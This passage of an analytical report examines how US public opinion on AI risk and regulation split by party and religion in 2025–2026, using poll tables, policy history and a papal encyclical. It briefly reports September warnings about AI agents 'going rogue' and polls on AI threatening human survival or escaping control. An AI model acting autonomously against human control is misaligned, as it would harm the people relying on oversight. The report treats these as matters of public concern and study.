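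The vote makes the party look more united against preemption than it was. Cruz also voted to strike the measure once he had lost, and the head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media thought it might have survived only hours earlier. Republican opponents talked mainly about children, fake videos of real people, jobs and the rights of states, rather than catastrophe. Cruz blamed the defeat partly on "radical left-wing groups" that wanted "woke AI", and did not mention the Republican governors. He was trying to make support for state rules a left-wing position, but too many prominent conservatives held it at the time for that to work.

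Senate Democrats all opposed the moratorium, so their voters heard one message, while Republican voters heard Cruz and the White House support it and Blackburn, Sanders and Heritage oppose it. Zaller's model predicts that cues like these will produce a modest gap on regulation, with Democrats fairly united and attentive Republicans divided. The cues may not have changed many minds, however. Pew finished its June interviews two weeks before the vote, so the vote can't have caused the equal concern that Pew found. Experiments such as those by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, measure the effect of a cue better than any poll.

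### Populists, investors and superintelligence

Republicans kept quarrelling after the vote. Populists such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, see the AI companies as a threat to workers and families, and don't much like the people who run them. Investors such as Sacks and Marc Andreessen think that state laws could cost the United States its lead over China. In September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced systems to federal tests, including tests for loss of control, so a well-known conservative was publicly taking one of the more extreme AI risks seriously.

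In October the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and several religious leaders. The statement was about the danger itself, unlike the fight over state laws, and a Republican who trusted Bannon or a Democrat who trusted Rice could agree with it without breaking with their own side. But the best-known political signers were broadcasters and former officials, who have large audiences but can't commit a party to anything.

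Donors on both sides of the debate over AI regulation planned to support candidates in both parties, which suggests they were unsure where the parties would end up, or at least had not given up on either. In August, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates in both parties who favoured light regulation. In November, two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, announced rival funds for candidates in both parties who wanted stricter rules.

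The White House tried preemption again in December. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports that Trump's officials and Republican lawmakers had just failed to get it into a defence bill that Congress had to pass. On December 11 Trump instead signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

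The order also directed two of Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. These exemptions look like a concession to the Republicans who had rebelled in July, but they apply only to the proposed law and don't limit the task force's lawsuits. The order's example of a bad state law is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it says may force AI models to give false answers. The order doesn't mention loss of control or extinction, so a Republican who took a cue from it would have learned to associate state AI rules with the left's views on race and sex, but would have learned nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

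### Two polls from the autumn

In October 2025, three months after the Senate fight, Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They published the results in June 2026 as *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. In the survey, 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society. Well over a third of each group chose "somewhat", which is an easy answer to give, but the share choosing one of the two strongest answers was also nearly the same across the groups, between 47% and 50%.

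The respondents came from a commercial online panel, where careless answers can shrink a partisan gap, though probably not by enough to matter here. A bigger limitation is that the survey introduced AI with ordinary uses, such as self-driving cars and photo apps, so people who called AI risky weren't necessarily thinking of catastrophe.

Eom and colleagues write in their summary that 84.2% of Republicans expected AI to be at least somewhat beneficial to society, compared with 74.1% of Democrats, but the figures in their table are 75.6% and 75.5%. The 84.2% figure matches the share of Republicans who saw risks, so it looks like a copying error and is not reliable evidence of a partisan gap.

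The parties did differ on federal funding for AI research, which 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported in the same survey. If people were backing whatever their own president promotes, Republicans would have been the more supportive party. Democrats may have been thinking of science funding in general, which would make this another case of an older disagreement affecting answers about AI.

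Energy use is a clearer case. In September 2025, AP-NORC (2025) and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute (EPIC) asked 3,154 adults about the environmental impact of several industries. AI worried people most, with 41% very or extremely concerned, compared with 29% for cryptocurrency, 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. The figure for AI was 49% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans, a gap of 13 points. Geman, who reported the party figures for Axios, says they include people who were only "somewhat" concerned, but that can't be right, because 72% of all adults were at least somewhat concerned.

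The table shows these results with the others from 2025. The Wisconsin figures keep independents separate, while Pew's group people who lean toward a party with that party's members. EPIC's summary does not include this detail.

| Question | Month | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| AI very or extremely risky for society | October | 49 | 47 | +2 |
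| AI will do more to hurt than help the economy | September | 38 | 32 | +6 |
| AI will do more to hurt than help me personally | September | 30 | 23 | +7 |
| AI will do more to hurt than help the environment | September | 37 | 28 | +9 |
| Very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact | September | 49 | 36 | +13 |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI | March | 36 | 54 | −18 |
| Trust the European Union to regulate AI | March | 54 | 33 | +21 |

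The gap was close to zero when pollsters asked about AI in general, and it grew when they mentioned something the parties already disagreed about, such as the environment or the federal government. Even the environmental gap was modest, with a correlation of about 0.13, so party explains less than 2% of the variation in who was very concerned. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that Democrats worried more than Republicans about every industry in the poll and that the difference was smallest for AI. So Democrats' greater worry about AI's energy use looks like their usual worry about the environment, with a slightly smaller gap between the parties.

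The same poll suggests that data centers won't divide the parties neatly. Only 15% of rural Americans thought AI would do more to help society than hurt it, compared with 25% of people in cities, and EPIC links rural data centers to higher local energy demand and utility bills. Rural areas vote heavily Republican, so many of the people living near data centers being built are Republicans, while the Republican president wants to build them faster.

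## 2026: Democrats become the more worried party

In 2025, Anderson and Bishop reported that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life. The 2026 polls suggest that Democrats were then overtaking Republicans in concern, rather than that the parties had reached agreement. Democrats gave the more worried answer to every question in the table below about AI's harms, its speed, the people in charge of it or the rules for it. Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise, but they all run in the opposite direction from Pew's gaps in 2021 and 2023.

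Pew, Annenberg and AP-NORC (2026) count independents who lean towards a party with that party. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, lists independents separately, so its party figures probably leave leaners out. YouGov's opt-in polls for The Economist also list independents separately. YouGov asked about the speed of AI development in May, and YouGov (2026) asked again in July. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a September question on how serious AI's risks are.

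*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes AP-NORC's September survey of 2,140 adults, and *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers a June survey of 3,488. Two other polls need more caution. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The results sheet *Trump and AI* (2026) covers a September online poll of 1,007 likely voters and names no sponsor. Both polls report independents separately.

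| Topic | Answer | Pollster and month (2026) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | AI's effect on the US will be negative | Annenberg, Feb–Mar | 45 | 38 | +7 |
| Harm | Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac, Mar | 49 | 28 | +21 |
| Harm | More harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac, Mar | 59 | 52 | +7 |
| Harm | Pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society | YouGov, May | 59 | 46 | +13 |
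| Harm | AI's effect on the US will be negative | Annenberg, Jun–Jul | 41 | 36 | +5 |
| Harm | AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, Sep | 53 | 29 | +24 |
| Speed | Too fast | YouGov, May | 77 | 68 | +9 |
| Speed | Too quickly | YouGov, Jul | 68 | 56 | +12 |
| Speed | Too quickly | AP-NORC, Sep | 76 | 54 | +22 |
| Trust | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | Pew, Feb | 74 | 61 | +13 |
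| Trust | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | Pew, Feb | 65 | 53 | +12 |
| Trust | The people leading AI don't represent my interests | Quinnipiac, Mar | 54 | 35 | +19 |
| Rules | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, Feb–Mar | 77 | 53 | +24 |
| Rules | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac, Mar | 88 | 59 | +29 |
| Rules | Government should review advanced models before release | AI Policy Institute, Jun | 76 | 64 | +12 |
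| Rules | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, Jun–Jul | 80 | 58 | +22 |
| Priorities | US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew, Jun | 34 | 54 | −20 |
| Priorities | Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, Sep | 80 | 73 | +7 |

### Is AI moving too fast?

A change in the answer options probably explains most of why both parties seem less worried, and further apart, in YouGov's July poll than in its May poll. The national percentages add up to 100 in May but only 89 in July, apparently because only the July poll let people answer "not sure". Among those who gave a definite answer in July, 71% said AI was advancing too quickly, the same as in May.

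The growth in the gap from 9 to 12 points means little for the same reason, since Republicans may just have been more willing to say they weren't sure. The increase is also well within sampling error. The July poll had roughly 500 people from each party, which gives a margin of error of about ±8 points on the gap and ±11 on a change in the gap, and the formulas for these margins understate the error in an opt-in sample.

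AP-NORC's September poll found a much wider gap of 22 points. If the party groups made up the same shares of its sample as in its April poll, the margin of error on that gap is about ±6 points, so the parties certainly differed. It is less clear whether they had moved apart since July, because the two pollsters' gaps differ by 10 points, which is about the margin of error on that difference.

AP-NORC also counts leaners with the parties, but that should make its gap narrower than YouGov's, so it can't explain why the gap is wider. The wording of the question might. AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development in the United States, and mentioning the country may remind people of the race with China, which matters more to Republicans.

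In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. If the two parties are the same size, that is a correlation of 0.23, so party accounts for about 5% of the variation in who holds this view. By the same formula, party accounts for about 29% of the variation in who told Gallup in March 2026 that global warming had begun. The gap on AI is between the gaps Gallup found on climate in 2004 and 2008. But most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, whereas by 2004 most Republicans did not think warming had begun.

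The national share of people who think AI is moving too fast changed by much less than the gap between the parties. About two-thirds of adults told Pew Research Center in February that AI was advancing too quickly, and 64% said the same to AP-NORC in September. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to say so.

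### How serious are the risks?

In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious. In the nearest earlier poll, by Quinnipiac in March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. The two pollsters asked different questions, but the gap was 21 points in March and 24 in September, which gives no reason to think that the parties moved further apart over the summer.

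The 1-point gap in Pew's June 2025 survey and the 21-point gap in Quinnipiac's are poor evidence of a leap, because the two questions measure different things. Quinnipiac's gap is in the share of each party that is very concerned, while Pew's question has people weigh concern against excitement and isn't designed to measure how strongly they worry. In Quinnipiac's results, the parties differ much more in how strongly they worry than in whether they do. Half of Republicans chose "somewhat concerned", and including that answer, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. The same respondents were only 7 points apart on whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and also 7 points apart on whether they were excited about AI (38% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats).

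Pew's question has the longest record, so it would still be the best check on whether the trends of 2023 to 2025 continued. McClain and Park report that 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited that June, up from 50%, but they break this down by age rather than party. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 47% to 55% in a year. Young adults lean Democratic, so this may have widened the gap between the parties a little, but they are too small a part of either party to change it much.

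In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to expect AI to have a negative effect over ten years on each of 13 subjects, by 11 points on average. The gap was widest on the environment (21 points), jobs (16) and the economy (15), and narrowest on medical research (4), mental health (6) and competition with China (7). Each gap has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so only the wider ones are reliable individually. The pattern resembles that of autumn 2025, when mentioning the environment brought out an older disagreement between the parties.

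The theory of identity-protective cognition predicts wider partisan gaps in beliefs about the country than in beliefs about one's own life. Quinnipiac's results on jobs fit this prediction. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but among employed people, 24% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete.

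Annenberg's results do not fit the theory. In its spring survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Sampling error alone probably does not explain such a large disagreement between the two surveys. Fear of losing hours is milder and more common than fear of obsolescence, and it may also be more partisan, but nobody could have predicted that from the theory.

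Demographics don't explain much of the gap. In Quinnipiac's poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned. If the share of women were 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, that would account for about 1 point of the 21-point gap. Education made almost no difference. Democrats and Republicans also used AI about equally often. In the summer, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans told Annenberg that they had used it many times or almost every day in the past month.

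Independents were nearer to the Democrats on most of these questions. Quinnipiac found 42% of them very concerned, and 45% told YouGov that the risks were very serious. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 64% of independent voters had an unfavourable view of AI, slightly more than the 61% of Democrats. Republicans may therefore have become unusually relaxed, rather than Democrats unusually alarmed. That would fit the idea that Republicans are reassured because their own president promotes AI. But most independents also disapprove of Trump, so his support for AI could instead have made Democrats and independents more worried about it.

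### Human extinction

Other poll questions asked about the gravest risk, human extinction. In September a second Quinnipiac release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But in a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, only 27% said extinction was likely, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

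These are national totals, so they can't show whether the parties have changed places since 2023, when Trump voters were more likely than Biden voters to agree that AI could threaten humanity's future. If fear of AI had become a mark of Democratic identity, that order should have reversed by now, and by more than it has on questions about daily life. Asking the same question about human survival or loss of control at two different times, and reporting the answers by party, would be more useful than a dozen more polls on AI in general.

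According to Goddard's summary of the Politico poll, Americans broadly recognised serious risks, and Trump's voters stood out for wanting to stay ahead of other countries. The disagreement seems to be about what to do rather than whether the danger exists, though a short summary is weak evidence for that.

### Has the gap grown?

Quinnipiac is one of the few pollsters to have asked about AI in the same words a year apart, which makes its April 2025 poll valuable (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025).

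| Answer | Democrats, 2025 → 2026 (%) | Republicans, 2025 → 2026 (%) | Partisan gap, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in my daily life | 50 → 59 | 46 → 52 | +4 → +7 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 83 → 88 | 57 → 59 | +26 → +29 |
| Businesses aren't open enough about using AI | 81 → 84 | 69 → 67 | +12 → +17 |
| The people leading AI don't represent my interests | 37 → 54 | 29 → 35 | +8 → +19 |

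The gap between the parties widened on all four questions, but if each party made up about 30% of each sample, the margin of error on a change in the gap is about ±12 points. Even the 11-point rise, from 8 to 19, on whose interests AI's leaders represent is just within that margin. The agreement among the four questions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people answered all of them, so one unusual sample could have shifted all four gaps.

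Both parties became more worried about harm in daily life, Democrats by 9 points and Republicans by 6. This is mostly a general rise in worry, with at most a little sorting by party.

Annenberg's panel shows no sign of sorting between spring and summer. The party gap on whether the government had regulated AI too little went from 24 points to 22, because Republicans moved towards that answer slightly more than Democrats did. The gap on AI's overall effect went from 7 to 5, and the gap in opposition to local data centers from 18 to 15. All of these changes are within sampling error, but 93% of the spring respondents took part again, so a large shift is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

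Strong opposition to data centers moved in the other direction. It rose from 37% to 54% among Democrats and from 24% to 36% among Republicans. The gap between the parties widened from 13 points to 18, which is also too small a change to rely on.

The strongest evidence of sorting is still the change in the partisan gaps in trust that Pew measured between 2024 and February 2026. The evidence of sorting on the danger itself comes from comparing answers to different questions. Republicans were clearly the more worried party in 2023, and Democrats clearly were in 2026, but it is not known how much the gap widened during 2026.

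These polls also don't show whether the gap is widest among people who follow AI closely. Quinnipiac's tables divide respondents by party and by how much they say they know about AI, but not by both at once. Overall, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. That pattern could differ between the parties, as it does on climate change.

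### Trust in the companies

Opinion of some AI companies has become partisan faster than opinion of AI itself. Axios and the Harris Poll rank the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in the United States. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. These gaps are differences between average scores, so they aren't comparable to the gaps between percentages in the tables.

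Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of 1 point. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in the year Anthropic had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards that stop the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans simply adopted the White House's view of a company and Democrats took the opposite view, that refusal should have lowered Anthropic's support among Republicans and raised it among Democrats. A gap of 1 point suggests that neither happened on a large scale. Many people may not have heard of the dispute, or it may have been too recent to affect Anthropic's general reputation.

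John Gerzema, the head of the Harris Poll, makes a bolder claim, that people are quickly drawing "cultural fault lines" over whether AI is a benefactor or an oligarchy. In the survey, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. But people are poor at remembering what they used to think, and someone who likes AI now may assume that they used to like it less. YouGov (2026) had also found in February that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI.

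The industry isn't popular with Republicans either. Pew found that 53% of them had little or no confidence in AI companies, and in September 74% of all adults told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Democrats seem to be concerned about whose interests the companies serve. The share of Democrats who said that AI's leaders did not represent their interests rose by 17 points in a year, the largest change in any of Quinnipiac's repeated questions. The share also rose among independents, from 43% to 54%, so dislike of the Republican Party can't fully explain the change.

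### Common aims

Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), on the September AP-NORC poll, opens with the claim that worries about AI cross party lines. The claim is fair, even though the same poll contains the 22-point gap on speed. Eight in ten adults thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting American workers. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held each view, and that they agreed on the importance of promoting innovation. They disagreed about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

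Republicans and Democrats can both want humans to keep control of AI and still disagree about whether to slow its development. A Republican who trusts the administration to ensure that control will see no need to slow down, while a Democrat who doesn't trust it will see a need to. The question about aims is also easy to agree on, since hardly anyone favours losing control of AI. The answers are therefore weak evidence that the parties would support the same measures.

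There is better evidence that the parties overlap on regulation. In the summer, 58% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little, and in March, 59% told Quinnipiac that it wasn't doing enough. In June, 64% told the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, that they would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. The group has an interest in a high figure, but its result is close to those of the two university polls. The gap between the parties is wide mainly because so many Democrats want stricter rules, at least 80% in both university polls.

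The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) describes AI as "a relatively nonpartisan issue", but its interviews date from October 2025. Democrats and Republicans are still roughly as likely as each other to see some risk in AI, but they now differ on how serious it is.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Even if every opponent had been a Republican, they would have made up only about a third of the party. In the same poll, 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down.

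Support for putting safety first is weaker among some Republicans when it could mean falling behind China. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. A Politico poll in May gave respondents a choice between making AI safe even if China develops it faster and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. According to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), 54% of Trump voters who don't identify with his Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement chose safety. MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%. The samples differ, so the drop from 73% is only a rough measure of the effect of mentioning China.

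Both parties want safe AI but would give up different things to get it, and Pew's June survey supports this. In that survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world leader in AI. The age gap was wider, with 56% of adults aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 26% of those under 30. On the international effects of AI, 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

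Voters have not divided as Trump might have hoped on two policies where he has taken a clear position. He wants data centers built faster, but by the summer 54% of Republicans opposed new ones in their area and 19% supported them. He has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether Washington or the states should take the lead on regulation, 15% of each party chose the states. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government, by 57% to 47%, and many people in both parties weren't sure. Wanting Washington to take the lead doesn't necessarily mean wanting it to forbid state laws, but the answers show that voters hadn't yet adopted their leaders' positions in that dispute.

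### The president and the events of 2026

Democrats already had much less confidence than Republicans in AI companies in February, and in March they were 21 points more likely to be very concerned. The events that dominated AI news in the autumn therefore cannot have caused those gaps.

Those events might still have widened the gaps. In September there were warnings about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) going rogue. Executives at leading companies called for slower development, and Trump opposed them. He then signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on September 29. AP-NORC had finished interviewing the day before, so the accord can't have affected its results. The other events could have, but no poll measured each party's answers to the same question shortly before and after them.

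The national reaction to the warnings seems to have been muted. Quinnipiac found that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March, and 53% did in late September, after the warnings. People may think of rogue agents as separate from daily life, and 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so.

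Trump's position was unclear. He had campaigned for American dominance in AI, but on June 2 he signed an executive order asking developers to take part in voluntary government checks before releasing their most advanced models. Republican voters seem to have noticed both positions. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of them thought he put innovation first, 28% thought safety, and 30% weren't sure. Among Democrats, 63% said innovation and 3% said safety.

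An elite cue needs to be clear before followers can act on it, and this one was clearer to Democrats than to Republicans. It was also weaker than Trump's cues usually are. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. The unsure Republicans like the president but have not yet formed a view of his AI policy, so a clearer message from him might move many of them. Among Democrats, 86% already disapproved.

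Such a message could now reach more people. About half of adults told Pew in February that they had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022.

### Neither party owns the issue

The midterm campaign gave candidates a reason to take sides on AI, but voters did not clearly prefer either party on the issue. In April, a Fox News poll found that voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican edge in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage.

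Polls that let people reject both parties help explain these contradictions. In AP-NORC's September survey, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in an NBC News poll in late February and early March, 33% of registered voters thought both parties inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them. People who trust neither party but have to choose one will probably choose the party they usually vote for, so a small change in the sample can put either party ahead.

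Voters also had little reason to work out where the parties stood. In the survey Jain describes, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two. A candidate gains little by campaigning on an issue that so few people vote on, which limits how many partisan messages about AI reach the public. All the polls ended by the end of September, five weeks before the election, so they can't show whether the final weeks of the campaign changed this.

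## Religion and attitudes to AI risk

Many regular churchgoers vote Republican. If their faith makes them wary of AI while a Republican president promotes it, religion will slow the sorting of AI opinion by party. If they follow the president, religion will become one more way of telling the two parties apart. The evidence is limited because few pollsters report opinion on AI by religion, and most that do are Christian organisations that ask different questions.

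### Are religious people more worried?

The American Bible Society, which promotes Bible reading, surveyed 2,506 adults in January 2024, with a margin of error of ±2.73 points (Christian Today, *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence*). Practising Christians agreed most strongly that AI's bad side outweighs its good, averaging 3.4, compared with 3.1 among non-practising Christians and 2.9 among non-Christians (Foley, *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public*). They also agreed more strongly than non-Christians that AI would increase unemployment (3.7 against 3.3), so their worries were not only about religion.

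Barna Group, a Christian research firm, found no such difference in a November 2025 online survey of 1,514 adults, described in *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*. Among practising Christians, 57% called AI a threat, the same share as among all adults. Practising Christians were more likely to say that AI was improving their lives (66%, compared with 53% of all adults).

Barna scored people on how much risk and how much opportunity they saw in AI. Among practising Christians, 19% scored high on both, compared with 10% of non-practising Christians and 7% of people with no faith. Barna concludes that deeper faith brings a stronger sense of both promise and danger, but the same pattern would appear if some respondents carelessly agreed with every statement, including that they are devout. Barna's age results are another reason for caution. Only 6% of baby boomers scored high on risk,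 compared with 38% of the youngest generation, yet in June of that year Pew had found over-65s more worried than under-30s.

For *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lifeway Research asked 1,200 Protestant churchgoers in September 2025 whether they agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity." According to Christianity Today (2026), 28% disagreed and 11% weren't sure, which leaves about 61% who agreed. Agreement was higher among people with evangelical beliefs (67%) than among the rest (55%), and higher among Baptists (62%) than among Methodists (48%). But people who care more about Christianity have more reason to worry about anything that might influence it, so these answers are a poor guide to how dangerous they think AI is.

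Academic studies are no more consistent. *God or the Machine?* (2026) links stronger religiosity to more anxiety about AI among 1,021 Chileans, and to more negative attitudes among 411 religious Americans. One suggested reason is a moral objection to "playing God". But *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that religious people were more open to asking chatbots for moral advice, in two samples totalling 695 Americans. This seemed to be mainly because they sought moral advice more often from all kinds of sources. Both findings could be true, since a person can consult a chatbot and still think AI is dangerous.

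### Separating religion from party

Comparing religious with non-religious people can mislead because white evangelicals are mostly Republicans and people with no religion are mostly Democrats. Suppose 80% of white evangelicals are Republicans and 20% are Democrats, while 30% of non-religious people are Republicans and 70% are Democrats. Suppose also that faith has no effect on opinions of AI, so an evangelical Republican answers as any other Republican does. The table combines these invented shares with real party figures from Pew (including those Anderson and Bishop reported for 2025) and from AP-NORC's 2026 poll.

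| Answer | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | White evangelicals (%) | No religion (%) | Apparent effect of religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2023 | 59 | 46 | 56.4 | 49.9 | +6.5 |
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2025 | 50 | 51 | 50.2 | 50.7 | −0.5 |
| AI is developing too fast, 2026 | 54 | 76 | 58.4 | 69.4 | −11.0 |

Even if their faith had no effect on their views, white evangelicals would seem unusually worried in 2023 and unusually relaxed in 2026. A raw comparison of religious groups can also hide a real effect. If faith made people in both parties 11 points more likely to think AI is developing too fast, the groups would still give the same answer in 2026, and religion would seem not to matter.

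A shift among Republicans may explain why the American Bible Society and Barna got different results. Practising Christians lean Republican, and Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. That fall alone could have removed most of a difference between practising Christians and everyone else. But the two organisations asked different questions, so this explanation is only a guess.

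A better test is to compare people who belong to the same party and are alike in other ways. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, did this with a regression on an opt-in survey of 1,330 adults from May 2024. Respondents rated their worry from 1 to 7 about eight possible results of AI, such as fake election videos, a robot recommending cancer treatment and robots that look like kittens teaching small children to read. With party, sex, race, education, income and several attitudes to technology held constant, average worry was 0.08 points higher, give or take about 0.04, for each step up a seven-point scale of religiosity. The most religious people were therefore about half a point more worried than the least religious. Women were 0.27 points more worried than men, and party made no significant difference.

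Some of that effect may be due to age, which the published regression does not include. Older Americans tend to be more religious, and they were also more worried about AI at the time. The regression could also understate the effect, because it holds trust in science constant, and religion may influence worry partly through that trust. In 2024, religious Americans were somewhat more troubled by particular uses of AI, but religiosity did not predict whether people opposed further development of AI or thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

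*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) examines attitudes to AI that could have experiences of its own. It takes into account age, sex, left-right politics and use of AI, but apparently not education. More religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating such AI now, and to support banning it, while people further to the right were less likely to support regulation. A religious conservative therefore has one trait associated with more support for regulation and one associated with less. Among AI researchers, however, the more religious were more likely to want governments to encourage this kind of AI.

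Religion probably still predicts some kinds of concern once party is held constant, but the effect is small. Both regressions predate 2026, when Democrats became clearly the more worried party, and the effect may have changed since.

### Human dignity and human extinction

Many religious objections to AI would apply even if it worked perfectly, so they are distinct from the fear that AI will escape human control. A person may think, for example, that a machine should never counsel the dying or befriend a child, however safe it is.

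Objections to AI in spiritual and personal life are common well beyond the churches. In a Pew survey of about 5,000 Americans, 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God (Church Times, *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul*, 2025). In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) found that 63% of registered voters opposed children having AI friends or companions, though 23% would allow exceptions. Far fewer Americans than that attend church every week, so these objections must be shared by many secular people.

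In a Barna survey reported by Christianity Daily, about half of practising Christians trusted AI to help with spiritual growth, but 83% worried that it could misinterpret Scripture. So did 74% of all adults and 94% of pastors. This worry is about bad advice, so a better chatbot might relieve it.

Survey results on loss of control and extinction are much harder to find by religion, but 73% of all adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about human survival. Roughly six in ten American adults are Christians, so even if every unconcerned person in the poll were a Christian, about 55% of Christians would still be concerned. Christians could still be more or less worried than everyone else, and white evangelicals are a small enough group that their views could be very different from those of adults overall.

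### What religious leaders have said

Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has made AI one of his main subjects. Within days of his election, he said AI had influenced his choice of name, because the previous Pope Leo had written about workers during the industrial revolution. On May 25, 2026, the Vatican released *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching). Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) describes the 83-page letter as an attack on the power of the largest technology companies, with warnings that AI could widen inequality and weaken democracy. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), Leo compared the race to build AI to the Tower of Babel. Both outlets lead with warnings about power, truth and human dignity rather than extinction.

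The Pope remains in contact with the AI industry. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the Pope's first encyclical, and church leaders have held talks with Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US bishops' conference (USCCB).

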